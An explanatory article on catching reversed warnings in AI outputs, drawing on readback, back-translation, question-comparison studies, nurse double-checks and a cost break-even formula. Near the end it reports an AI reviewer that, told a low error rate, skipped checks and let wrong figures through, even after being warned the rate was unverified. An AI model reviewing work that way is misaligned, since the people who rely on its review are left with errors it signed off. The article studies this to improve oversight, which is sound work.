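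People often skip items on a checklist. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports a hospital simulation in which staff completed a median of one of seven double-check items before giving an opioid. Nearly half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. A short list that makes the reviewer write down the dose or the prohibition would be harder to skip than a column of tick boxes, though this too is an inference rather than a trial result.

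### Restating the instruction

In aviation readback, a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction aloud so that the controller can correct any misunderstanding. Hospitals use a similar method for spoken orders. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found it in 111 of 151 drug orders during trauma care. The study followed an incident in which an incomplete spoken order led to a patient receiving the wrong type of blood. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 surgical staff, who largely agreed that readbacks reduce errors, but their opinions are weak evidence of this.

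Readback works because the controller knows the original instruction. If an altered chatbot reply recommends ibuprofen, a second person will restate it as "take ibuprofen", and nothing will seem wrong. The person comparing the restatement with the source has to notice the conflict. The second person shouldn't see anyone else's summary first, because it would shape what they expect to read.

Back-translation is the closest tested version of a review arranged to catch reversals. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023) reports that back-translation helped doctors identify critical errors in Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions.

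### Asking the same questions of both texts

A reviewer can also turn the source into questions, answer them separately from the source and from the output, and look for answers that differ. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated this for translations:

1. A language model extracts individual facts from the source, and an entailment check removes any that the source contradicts.
2. A model writes questions about the remaining facts.
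3. It answers each question from the source, and again from a back-translation of the output.
4. A program scores how similar the two sets of answers are. A low score suggests a mistranslation.

On planted errors, the average score was 0.815 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those in which a word or phrase had changed meaning. The gap was much smaller on natural errors, where translations without errors averaged 0.736 and those with critical errors averaged 0.688. The method still agreed with professional translators' accept-or-reject decisions in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for the best alternative. It had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small".

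Whether a review catches a reversal depends heavily on the questions it uses. "Which medicine does the warning mention?" has the same answer, "ibuprofen", in both the correct and the reversed text. The answer to "May the patient take ibuprofen?" changes from "no" to "yes". Only 15.7% of the questions in *AskQE* asked whether something was true, while almost half asked for a quantity or a definition. A company looking for reversals should probably write more yes-or-no questions. Their one-word answers also avoid the problem with word overlap.

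The same researchers then tested whether this helps people. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to pass on to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were unsafe. Each participant received one of four kinds of help:

| Help for the reader | Correct decisions |
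|---|---|
| Table of questions with answers from both texts | 76.5% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| AI explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% |

Error highlights were the only type of help that didn't significantly improve decisions, probably because they marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. The difference between the question table and back-translation could be due to chance. AI explanations led people to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the question table. When a table shows two conflicting answers, readers can judge the conflict themselves instead of relying on the AI's judgment.

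Participants were generally better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones. In ordinary use, where far fewer than half of outputs are bad, they might reject an even smaller share of the bad ones. The errors were of several types, so the 76.5% isn't a hit rate for reversals.

### A second reader

Two readers help only if they read independently. Chen and Howe note that in the laboratory, when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Whether a second look helps may depend on why the first one failed. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, while people more often missed the same faint target repeatedly. By analogy, someone whose attention lapsed might catch a missing "not" on another reading, but someone who knows no pharmacology will probably miss it every time, as will a colleague with the same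 background.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, so double reading has been tried there on a large scale. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. A later systematic review, cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. One hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to cause harm where staff double-checked, but those staff may also have been more careful in other ways.

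Many double checks aren't independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes "primed" checks, in which the second nurse just confirms what the first one says. The same thing can happen in a review of AI outputs when a colleague receives a draft with the comment "looks fine to me". The second reader should record a verdict before seeing the first reader's, and preferably know something that the first reader doesn't.

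### Keeping critical values in fields

A company can also store the details where errors are most dangerous in separate fields instead of free text. For example, the drug field might contain "ibuprofen" and the action field "avoid", with the dose field left empty. A program can check that these values exactly match an approved record before inserting them into a fixed sentence. Because a model doesn't write that sentence, it can't drop a "not" from it.

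The nearest evidence comes from hospitals' electronic medication systems, though these do much more than store values in fields. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes two Australian studies in which such systems modestly reduced drug errors. The benefit probably disappears when people bypass the fields. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* reports that 37 of 58 errors in giving drugs involved spoken orders in a unit with computerised ordering. Likewise, a correct field won't protect a reader who follows a reversed sentence elsewhere in the reply. If a model fills in the fields, someone still has to check them against the source.

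### Matching the procedure to what the checker has

| What the checker has | First step | What the reviewer then does |
|---|---|---|
| The original output | Run a program that marks every changed word | Judge the changes, starting with negations, numbers and exceptions |
| The source document | Answer yes-or-no questions separately from source and output | Read the source passage wherever the answers differ |
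| Only the request | Get a second answer from someone, or a different kind of model, that hasn't seen the first | Look up any point on which the answers disagree |
| Only the text | Look for advice that conflicts with the reasons given | Obtain a source before acting on anything dangerous |

A reviewer who has the original output doesn't need to compare it with the copy under review if the copy has a valid signature. If the reviewer has a source document, an entailment check can run alongside the questions, although both may make the same errors if the same model does them.

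Reading more carefully has limited value without a reference text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can find a ruling the AI left out of a legal draft only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. The same is true of a deleted warning. Generating a second answer to the original request is an easy way to redo the work, but that answer will repeat the mistake if both models encode the same misconception.

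### How much checking is worth the cost

The right amount of checking depends on what a missed reversal would cost. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a break-even error rate, below which checking costs more time than it saves:

q† = κ / (c − R),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, c is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, or ten hours, the break-even rate is 0.85%.

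At one reversal per 1,000 outputs, reading everything is worthwhile only if a missed reversal does more harm than losing 5,010 minutes of work, or about 84 hours. In the flagged pile, where about 4% of texts contain a reversal, the threshold is about two hours. A company that writes film recommendations can reasonably skip both the full review and the flagged pile, while one that gives advice on drug interactions can justify reading everything. These thresholds are based only on reversals, and a reviewer who also catches wrong dates and invented quotations gets more benefit from the same time.

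Reviewers also need to know how often errors occur. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs written by a smaller model, with nine figures in each. The instructions said that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and that an uncaught error would waste ten hours. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

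Warning the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. It had followed its instructions sensibly, since a full check isn't worthwhile at 3%. For dangerous instructions, a company should therefore require the check instead of leaving the decision to the reviewer.

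A company has to check many outputs before it can show that a model is safe to leave unchecked. To establish with 95% confidence that reversals are rarer than some rate q, it needs to check about 3/q outputs in a row and find none. For a rate of one reversal per 1,000, that means carefully checking about 3,000 outputs of the same kind.
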